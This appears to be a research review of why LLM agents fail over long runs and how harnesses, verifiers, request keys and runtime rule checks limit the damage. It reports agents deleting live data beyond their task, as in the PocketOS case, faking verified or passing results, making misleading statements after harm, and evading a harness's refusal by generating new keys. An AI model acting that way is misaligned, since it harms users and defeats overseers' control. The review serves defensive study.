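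In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually (41 runs), the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and continued anyway. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

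An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough to remove the error in only 35 of the 95 runs.

These figures call for caution for two reasons. First, a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no human checked a sample of its work. In 88 runs that already had human labels of the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of the human label 59% of the time and came later in only 11 runs. Second, every run in the sample failed. An agent that used the evidence to repair its error would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the study. The figures therefore describe only failed runs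 and don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of repair, even in failed runs. Human annotators found 381 errors in 50 such runs, drawn partly from the same public collection that Wang and colleagues used. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors, excluding the decisive one that made each run fail. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and the remaining 6.6% did no harm. For instance, one agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count.

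The two studies also differ on when the decisive error happens. In a larger set of 486 failed runs from customer service and software work, Qi and colleagues found that it often came in the middle of the run or later. They suggest that these agents spend a long time gathering information before making any important decision. Runs in TRAVERSE, a benchmark released by Rahman and colleagues, show a similar contrast. The median first mistake came at about step 14 in software runs, which had a median length of 23 steps, and at about step 7 in computer-use runs, which had a median length of 24. A check only at the start of a run would therefore catch some kinds of failure much better than others.

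Wang and colleagues also found a failure that no agent had caused. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the agent directing the others. In 25 of those runs, the harness failed silently, printing a final answer that no agent had written. This finding comes from a simple text search of the records, not Claude's judgment. In 21 of the 25 runs, human labelers had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed.

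### How models learn from their own errors

Neither set of trajectories can show that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce many errors anyway. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly by inserting errors into a model's history.

The researchers gave the model a task that requires almost no skill. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. *Turn accuracy* is the share of turns in which the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs in which every total so far is right. One mistake makes all the later totals wrong, even if every later addition is correct.

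Nearly all the models got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, whereas it is constant in the formula pⁿ.

The model might do worse over a long run because the context gets longer or because the context contains its own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

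Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. When their history was correct, they were almost perfect at turn 100.

The likely cause is the way developers train these models. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, so if many of the sums in a text are wrong, another wrong sum becomes more likely. The same tendency helps a model follow a few good examples from a user. It may also be related to the "momentum effect" that Anthropic suspected in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model continued a course of action because it had already started.

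Models that reason before answering did much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text as it began. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started fresh on each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

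For models without a reasoning mode, deleting earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its answers didn't fully remove it. A harness could clear earlier turns by periodically starting a fresh context, but it might lose instructions that the controller still needs.

Reasoning probably hasn't solved the problem for agents. In the word task, a model can ignore its earlier totals because the words and their numbers are all still in the context. An agent building software has to use the files it has already written and can't redo everything at each step. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was among those whose wrong steps clustered in the TRAVERSE runs. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of household tasks, web research and online shopping.

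### A simulated year of business

An error has much more time to spread in a run of thousands of steps. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether models stay coherent over a job of this length when each part is easy. The model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model they tested had some runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely escaped. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a lack of space doesn't explain them.

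The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the model $500 and one simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

Scores have risen quickly. The table combines averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) with newer results from a Chinese news post, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 15, 2026).

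| Model | Average balance after one year, rounded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at low prices. The steady tool use suggests that the breakdowns of 2025 are no longer typical of the strongest models.

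The formula pⁿ would have predicted a much worse result. If each message is a step and a model gets 99.9% of them right, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. But the business can recover from small errors. If the model orders too many crisps in March, it loses a few dollars and can order fewer in April. Andon Labs remarks that models misremember prices "all the time", and it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or had clearly made one up on purpose.

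The score also depends on much more than coherence. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, recognized the test and had read about it. According to 新智元, it suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. A single wrong belief, that every setback was a trap, could affect hundreds of purchases without producing an error message. But Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the low score. The model also had trouble keeping track of things, and the final balance doesn't show how much each weakness cost.

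### Finding the first mistake

Because so much evidence goes unused, a second model could check the record for it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught 74% of the failures they studied, although nobody reran the tasks to test this. Results for actual reviewers are less encouraging.

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the complete record of each run and asked for the number of the first wrong step. The table shows how often the models found it in runs that contained a wrong step.

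| Model | Software, exact step | Software, within three steps | Computer use, exact step | Biology, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

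There were only 38 biology runs, and they were much shorter, averaging about 12 steps when they contained a mistake. People also don't always agree on exactly which step contains the mistake, so a score of 100% wasn't possible. Even so, the best model missed the first mistake in about two-thirds of the software and computer-use runs. Qi and colleagues found much the same in failed software runs averaging 120 steps, where seven models identified the decisive error between 7% and 17% of the time.

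Deciding whether a run contains any mistake is easier, but the models erred in different ways. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized only 32% of those with a mistake. GPT-5.5 recognized 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged contained no mistake. Flagging every run would have been almost as precise, since just over half of the software runs contained a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, solely to go through a run step by step and label each step correct or wrong. They first trained it on 1,904 runs with written explanations of the labels, then improved it through reinforcement learning.

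The reward had to allow for the fact that most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, a model could score 0.5 by calling every step correct, without finding a single mistake. Scout's reward for a run with a mistake uses their product instead:

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v,

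where v is 1 if Scout correctly decides that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Calling every step correct now makes R_i zero, and calling every step wrong makes R_c zero, so both strategies lose the larger part of the reward.

In software and computer-use runs, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. It could also locate them in runs from biology, a field it hadn't trained on. The researchers also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 alone succeeded 81.8% of the time. Choosing with Scout gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain was smaller on software repair, where choosing with Scout gave 78.0% and the best single agent reached 76.8%. Most of Scout's training runs came from command-line work, which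 may explain the difference. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the gain there amounts to seven or eight tasks.

Choosing among attempts works only if the agent can make several attempts without consequences, for example in separate copies of a code repository. It doesn't help with the sales report if all five attempts email the director. Rahman and colleagues propose using a verifier to stop a live run at its first mistake instead, but they tested Scout only on finished runs.

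A diagnosis can also improve the next attempt. When Qi and colleagues turned their system's diagnosis of a failed run into advice and reran the task, success rose by 10.8% on average. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace a user's complaint, such as one about a recommendation based on a wrong value, back to the step where the value first appeared. Starting from a complaint makes the search easier, but in an unattended run the complaint arrives only after the agent has delivered its result.

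### Harm in runs that succeed

All these methods target mistakes that threaten the task, but an agent can also complete the task and cause serious damage on the way. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the disk filled up while an agent was building a project, so the agent found the largest folder and deleted it. The project then built correctly and the run passed its test, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

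The researchers checked all the trajectories for such actions, including the successful ones. They found 65, mostly overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Many happened late in a long run, when the agent was short of space and cleared files to keep going. Others did nothing for the task at all, as when an agent killed the process recording its own session.

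These actions were rare, with 65 in more than 2,500 runs, though the count depends on which model did the checking. Between 3 and 14 successful runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. The audit also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would catch them.

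An ordinary search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. 54% of them were in steps labeled correct, because deleting a large folder is a sensible way to free up space unless somebody needs its contents.

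## Damage that cannot be undone, and ways to limit it

When an agent goes wrong, many harnesses can return it to an earlier point in the run by loading a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's state. This removes a wrong belief from the context and may restore files that the harness copied, but it does not undo anything else, such as a sent email, a payment or the deletion of a database. Three-quarters of the destructive actions in the TRAVERSE audit were irreversible in this sense.

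In the notation used earlier, the agent at step t has a context cₜ and the world is in state xₜ. Returning to step k has this effect:

(cₜ, xₜ) → (cₖ, xₜ).

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint resets its context but doesn't undo the actions it has taken since. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, the restored context shows the invoice as unpaid, and the obvious next step is to pay it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) works through such a case in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. The checkpoint recorded that the user had approved a payment, but not that the agent had made it. After the restore, the agent paid again under the same approval.

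A harness can create the same mismatch by removing an error from the agent's history while leaving the error itself in place. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this. The researchers took 319 moments when an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They changed only the history and left the wrong value in place. Adding a note that named the error and gave the right value raised the share of remaining entries the model got right to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two edits also differ in where the text appears and who seems to have written it, so truthfulness may not be the only cause.

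The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and varied both whether a change to the data had taken effect and whether the message in the model's history reported success or failure. Models completed more tasks when the message was true. When the change had not taken effect, they completed 45% of tasks after a true failure message and 28% after a false success message. When it had taken effect, they completed 49% after a true success message and 38% after a false failure message.

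### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor's programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

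1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
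4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's interface for programs (its API) carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

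Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the deletion request and reports that Railway later recovered the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) also reports the recovery, citing both Crane and Railway. According to Abdelwahab, the backups looked unavailable only because the deletion had removed their entries too. As in the DataTalks.Club deletion, the data seems to have survived because the provider still held copies that the customer couldn't see, and neither the agent nor Crane could have restored them.

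A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request through the API, the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about how much Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane complains that every token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens that work only for one project or one environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. The two accounts are partly compatible, because project and workspace tokens limit where a program can act, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token for managing domains could never delete a volume.

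### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presented this reply in a post as a written confession.

The reply is weak evidence of the agent's motives, because a language model answers such a question like any other, by producing text that fits the context. Here the context included the deletion and a request to explain it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details that came from the chatbot. Some parts of the reply are easy to check against the trajectory, such as whether the agent ever looked up which environments used the volume. It is much harder to confirm that the agent had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

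An agent's statements can also mislead the person trying to repair the damage. When Replit's programming agent deleted a user's database in July 2025, it told the user that it had panicked and that a rollback would not work. The claim about the rollback appears to have been misleading, according to Fortune (2025). The user would have done better to try the rollback or ask the provider.

### 290 reports of damaged files

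*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labeled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The model was a cause in 168 reports. The table shows the main ways it went wrong, and one report can count in several rows.

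| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | It deleted files when the user asked it to archive them |
| Widened the scope of the task | 50 | Told to delete only the files it had created, it deleted all the project's code |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | It acknowledged a rule and then skipped it |
| Lost an instruction from its context | 28 | The harness condensed a long history and dropped the rule |
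| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Trying to delete a file named "~", it deleted the user's home folder, which that symbol stands for |
| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 | It obeyed text planted in a web page |

A better model might follow more of the instructions in its context, but it can't follow one that is no longer there. The harness also contributed to 218 of the reports, often because its restrictions covered some ways of changing a file but not others.

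Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to report dramatic losses than small ones, so these figures don't show how often agents damage files in ordinary use.

### A file system that holds changes back

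Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither the agent nor the user can reliably tell from a command what it will do to the files. Their remedy is YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the real file system. It has three parts:

- *Staging.* YoloFS keeps a map from each file's path to its current contents. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty in the map and leaves the real file alone. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files change only when the user commits them, and the agent can't do this itself.
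- *Snapshots.* After each command, YoloFS records the state of the map and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay on record, so it can also reverse a mistaken return.
- *Permissions.* Nothing can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens certain paths. If no answer comes in time, it refuses.

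The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for style errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took for normal behavior. The real files were still intact in all three, so a user who reviewed the changes could have rejected them.

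On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and user interruptions fell from an average of 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The projects in the damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. An agent working on thousands of files might miss them.

YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the volume was on Railway's servers. If the file containing the token was outside the project, YoloFS might have asked for permission when the agent opened it.

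### When an action happens twice

An agent can also do lasting harm by repeating a step that was correct the first time. Suppose the controller sends a bank a request to pay a supplier $500. The bank makes the payment, but the network fails before the reply arrives, and the harness reports a timeout. The controller treats the timeout as a failed payment and sends the request again, so the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

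The controller can't determine from the timeout whether the bank never received the request, is still processing it, or has finished. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) judges an agent's decision by the consequences it would have in each case. The table applies this idea to the payment.

| The controller's next step | Bank never got the request | Bank still processing it | Payment made, reply lost |
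|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Check the account, and pay again if no payment appears | $500 | $1,000 | $500, if the account is up to date |
| Stop and report that the outcome is unknown | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Pay again with a label that lets the bank recognize the repeat | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Retrying a payment sometimes produces the right total, so a test that checks only the result can reward a lucky guess. Liu and colleagues therefore also record whether the controller had good reason to retry.

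An agent can repeat an action even when no tool call has timed out. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a shop checkout and correctly told the customer that the purchase had earned 155 loyalty points. When the customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result and ran the checkout again, which left the customer with 310 points. The checks on the agent's actions and replies passed, and only a check of the final balance caught the error.

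### Checking before trying again

A harness can check whether an action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested this in August 2026 with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*). After an unclear result, their code waits briefly, then looks for the intended effect. It reports success if it finds the effect, retries once if it finds that the effect is missing, and doesn't retry if it can't tell.

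The check has to cover the whole effect. For an invoice, it must confirm that

the row exists ∧ the invoice number matches ∧ the amount matches,

where ∧ means "and". A check that looked only for the row would accept a half-written record.

The study used two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Each task ran 25 times per setting. The comparison agent had instructions to retry after an error without checking.

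| Task | Faults | Success, retry only | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
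| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Success rates on the invoice task hardly changed, but the agent that only retried often wrote the same data twice. The drop in duplicates narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level in two of the six settings (activating a customer with low and medium faults). The comparison also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the retry-only agent was told not to make checks that a stronger model might make by itself.

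In a separate run on the customer task, the researchers tried checking without retrying. This gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying, and 58% and 42% for retrying alone. With so few runs, the two methods that included a check may not differ, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the check.

### Why a check can miss a payment in progress

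A much larger study supports this but also shows its limit. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated jobs involving bills, emails, posts and software releases. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then the original went through too.

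Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time T after the timeout if the first request never ran. To do so, it must send a second request by time T. Now suppose the first request is actually still in progress and takes effect at time δ, and that records take a further time λ to show a change. If

δ > T + λ,

every check the agent makes before resending looks exactly as it would if the first request had failed. The agent therefore sends the second request, and both take effect.

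Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking avoided duplicates 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour led to the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Agents did better when they could not check whether an action had already gone through. Because the strongest models usually asked a person in those cases, they duplicated 13% of the actions, compared with about 30% of those they could check. An out-of-date record can therefore do more harm than a missing one.

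Some harnesses retry failed calls automatically, before the model sees the error. In Li's tests, these retries lowered the share of jobs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicated action, the failure was silent because the agent reported that it had completed the job.

### Request keys, and how a model defeats them

The usual safeguard against duplicates is a *request key* (engineers call it an idempotency key), a unique label that the program attaches to a request. The service stores each key, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the first result instead of repeating the action. This works even when the first request is still in progress, which is why the last row of the payment table shows $500 in every column.

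When Li allowed a key on every action that needed one, agents attached it 98% of the time without prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

A conventional program retries by resending its stored request, but a model writes the request afresh each time and may generate a new reference number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a $500 bank transfer. The agent made the transfer, then crashed, and the harness restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer had the old reference number in its context, so it generated a new one, and the bank treated the request as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore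 and in none of the ten without. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect only once.

The model can change the key even when it has the old one. In a trial reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), the harness recognized and refused three repeats of completed work, and each time the model got around the refusal by using a new key. Requiring keys produced no detectable drop in harm, though the trial had only 17 cases and used one small model.

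Small changes in wording also affect some models' decisions. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and showed it a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when they called the second key a "candidate recovery key" in the prompt, but in 39 of 40 when they called it an "alternative key string". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

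The harness can avoid this problem by creating the key itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes it from selected inputs and recognizes repeats for 24 hours:

key = hash(selected inputs),

where a hash is a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. The difficulty is in choosing the inputs. If they include the payment's description, a model that rewrites "March invoice" as "invoice for March" gets a new key and pays twice. If they include only the recipient and the amount, the harness will block a second, legitimate payment of $500 to the same supplier.

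Trofimov and Novikov measured this trade-off on recorded runs in AppWorld. They looked at 30 cases in which an agent's code failed halfway and the agent's attempt to recover did harm. Keys computed from the inputs would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of these cases, depending on which inputs counted. But in 30 runs, the same keys would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

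Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of whatever key the model supplies on a retry. The harness would still have to recognize when two differently worded requests have the same purpose. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to compare them, but they have not built or tested it. Keys also expire, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an expired key no longer makes a retry safe.

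### What each remedy can restore

Checks and keys prevent one kind of harm, the repeated action. Four other measures apply more widely, but each leaves some damage in place.

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't restore | Effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Bring back deleted data until the delay ends | Overwritten data, sent emails, payments, leaked secrets | Would have kept the volume for 48 hours |
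| Snapshots and backups | Return files or a database to an earlier state | Work done since the last copy, and anything outside the copied system | Left a three-month gap until Railway recovered the data |
| Compensating actions | Reverse an effect with a new action, such as a refund | Data with no remaining copy, or the consequences in the meantime | No request could have recreated the data |
| Narrow credentials | Block actions outside the task | Nothing, since they only prevent damage | A token that could only manage domains would have failed to delete the volume |

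Delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon with a 48-hour delay, the company has until Sunday afternoon to cancel the deletion, so checking on Monday is too late. Alerting a person when the deletion starts would make the delay much more useful in an unattended run.

A backup needs to be stored where the request that deletes the original data can't delete it too. Restoring a backup can also create new errors, because other systems keep their current data. After Crane restored the three-month-old copy, PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

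Compensating actions require an accurate list of what has taken effect, because an agent that tries to clean up without knowing what it did can make things worse. Trofimov and Novikov found that about a quarter of recoveries from half-finished work did further harm, mostly in runs by older models. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted users' data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Even a successful reversal may be incomplete. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer still paid twice for a while.

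Narrow credentials would probably have been the simplest protection for PocketOS, but they don't help when the agent's permissions allow the damage. An agent that needs to delete old bookings can also delete the wrong ones. A one-time approval limits this only if the service itself records that the agent has used it. Zheng and colleagues showed that after a restore, an agent could reuse an old approval for a different deletion. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but it refused every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

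None of these measures can recall the sales report from the regional director's inbox. A mail tool could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, but that helps only if a person or a program checks the message during the delay.

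## Rules checked outside the model before each tool call

Some tool calls, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it is best to stop a harmful call before it runs. Developers usually list the rules in the controller's standing instructions and rely on it to follow them. *Runtime enforcement* instead puts the rules in ordinary code that checks each proposed tool call, and the harness runs only the calls that pass.

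Models often break rules given in the prompt. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 an airline's booking policy and had it serve simulated customers. Of the changes it made to the airline's data, 66.3% broke the policy, most often because the customer had not confirmed the change. The share falls to 36.8% if one "yes" can confirm several changes that the model announced together. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures in the same airline test, τ²-bench, left wrong data in the database without any tool error, because the tools accepted any call in the right format.

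### The enforcement loop

Runtime enforcement adds a test to the control loop:

1. The controller proposes a tool call.
2. The code adds the call to the history, which lists every earlier call with its inputs and result.
3. It looks up any facts that the rules depend on, such as who owns an order.
4. It tests the extended history against the rules.
5. If the history breaks no rule, the harness runs the call and records the result.
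6. If the history breaks a rule, the harness rejects the call and the controller has to propose another. After a set number of rejections, the harness records an error.

The harness allows a call only if the history would still satisfy every ban and ordering constraint after it. An empty history satisfies them all, so the history also satisfies them after every call, whatever the controller proposes. A rule in the prompt is part of the context cₜ and makes a forbidden call less likely under π(hₜ, aₜ | cₜ), but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero. The rule can also be lost when the harness condenses a long history.

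Narrow credentials also block calls in advance, but they apply to a whole kind of action. A rule can allow the cancellation of one booking and block the cancellation of another.

Even a few simple rules can help. Reddy and colleagues wrote four short functions that read the airline's database before each change. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance allow it. With these functions, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%, and a larger repeat of the test found nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. Success rose because a forbidden cancellation usually also makes the task fail, and blocking it lets the controller try something else.

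### Looking up an order before identifying the customer

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system for enforcing rules about the order of calls. Its basic rule is "before". This one requires the agent to open a file before reading it:

Before(read(f₁), True, open(f₂), f₁ = f₂).

The four parts are the call the rule restricts, a condition for when the rule applies (here, always), the earlier call it requires, and a condition linking the two calls (here, that both name the same file).

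In one test, a simulated customer named Sofia Li asked a shop to return a digital camera from order W8855135. The shop's policy was to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. An agent under a different safeguard, DynaGuard, looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C's rule for this lookup requires an earlier call to the tool that finds a customer by email, with the condition

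customer found ∧ owner of the order = that customer ∧ the order exists.

The table applies the rule to Li's request and adds a lookup of somebody else's order.

| Proposed call | Earlier identification | Owner in the database | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order W8855135 | None | Li | Reject |
| Find the customer by Li's email | None | Not needed | Run |
| Look up order W8855135 | Li | Li | Run |
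| Look up another order | Li | Someone else | Reject |

A check based only on the history could not reject the last call, because the history doesn't show who owns the order. Agent-C gets this information from read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. It uses another such function for refunds, which must go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although the prompt contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

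### What the solver tests

Agent-C translates the rules and the history into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a *solver*, which is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Requiring the history to satisfy every rule at every moment would be too strict. If a rule requires the agent to close each file after opening it, this test would block every opening, because the file hasn't been closed yet.

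The solver therefore tests whether the run could still end well. With H for the history, a for the proposed call and Ψ for the rules, Agent-C allows a if

(the run begins with H, then a) ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible continuation obeys all the rules. Opening a file passes, because the agent can close it later. Looking up Li's order too early fails, because no later call can change what came first. If the solver doesn't find that the formula is satisfiable, the call doesn't run.

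Agent-C can't force the agent to close the file. If the agent tries to finish without making a required call, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error. Its guarantee for "after" rules therefore covers only runs that end normally.

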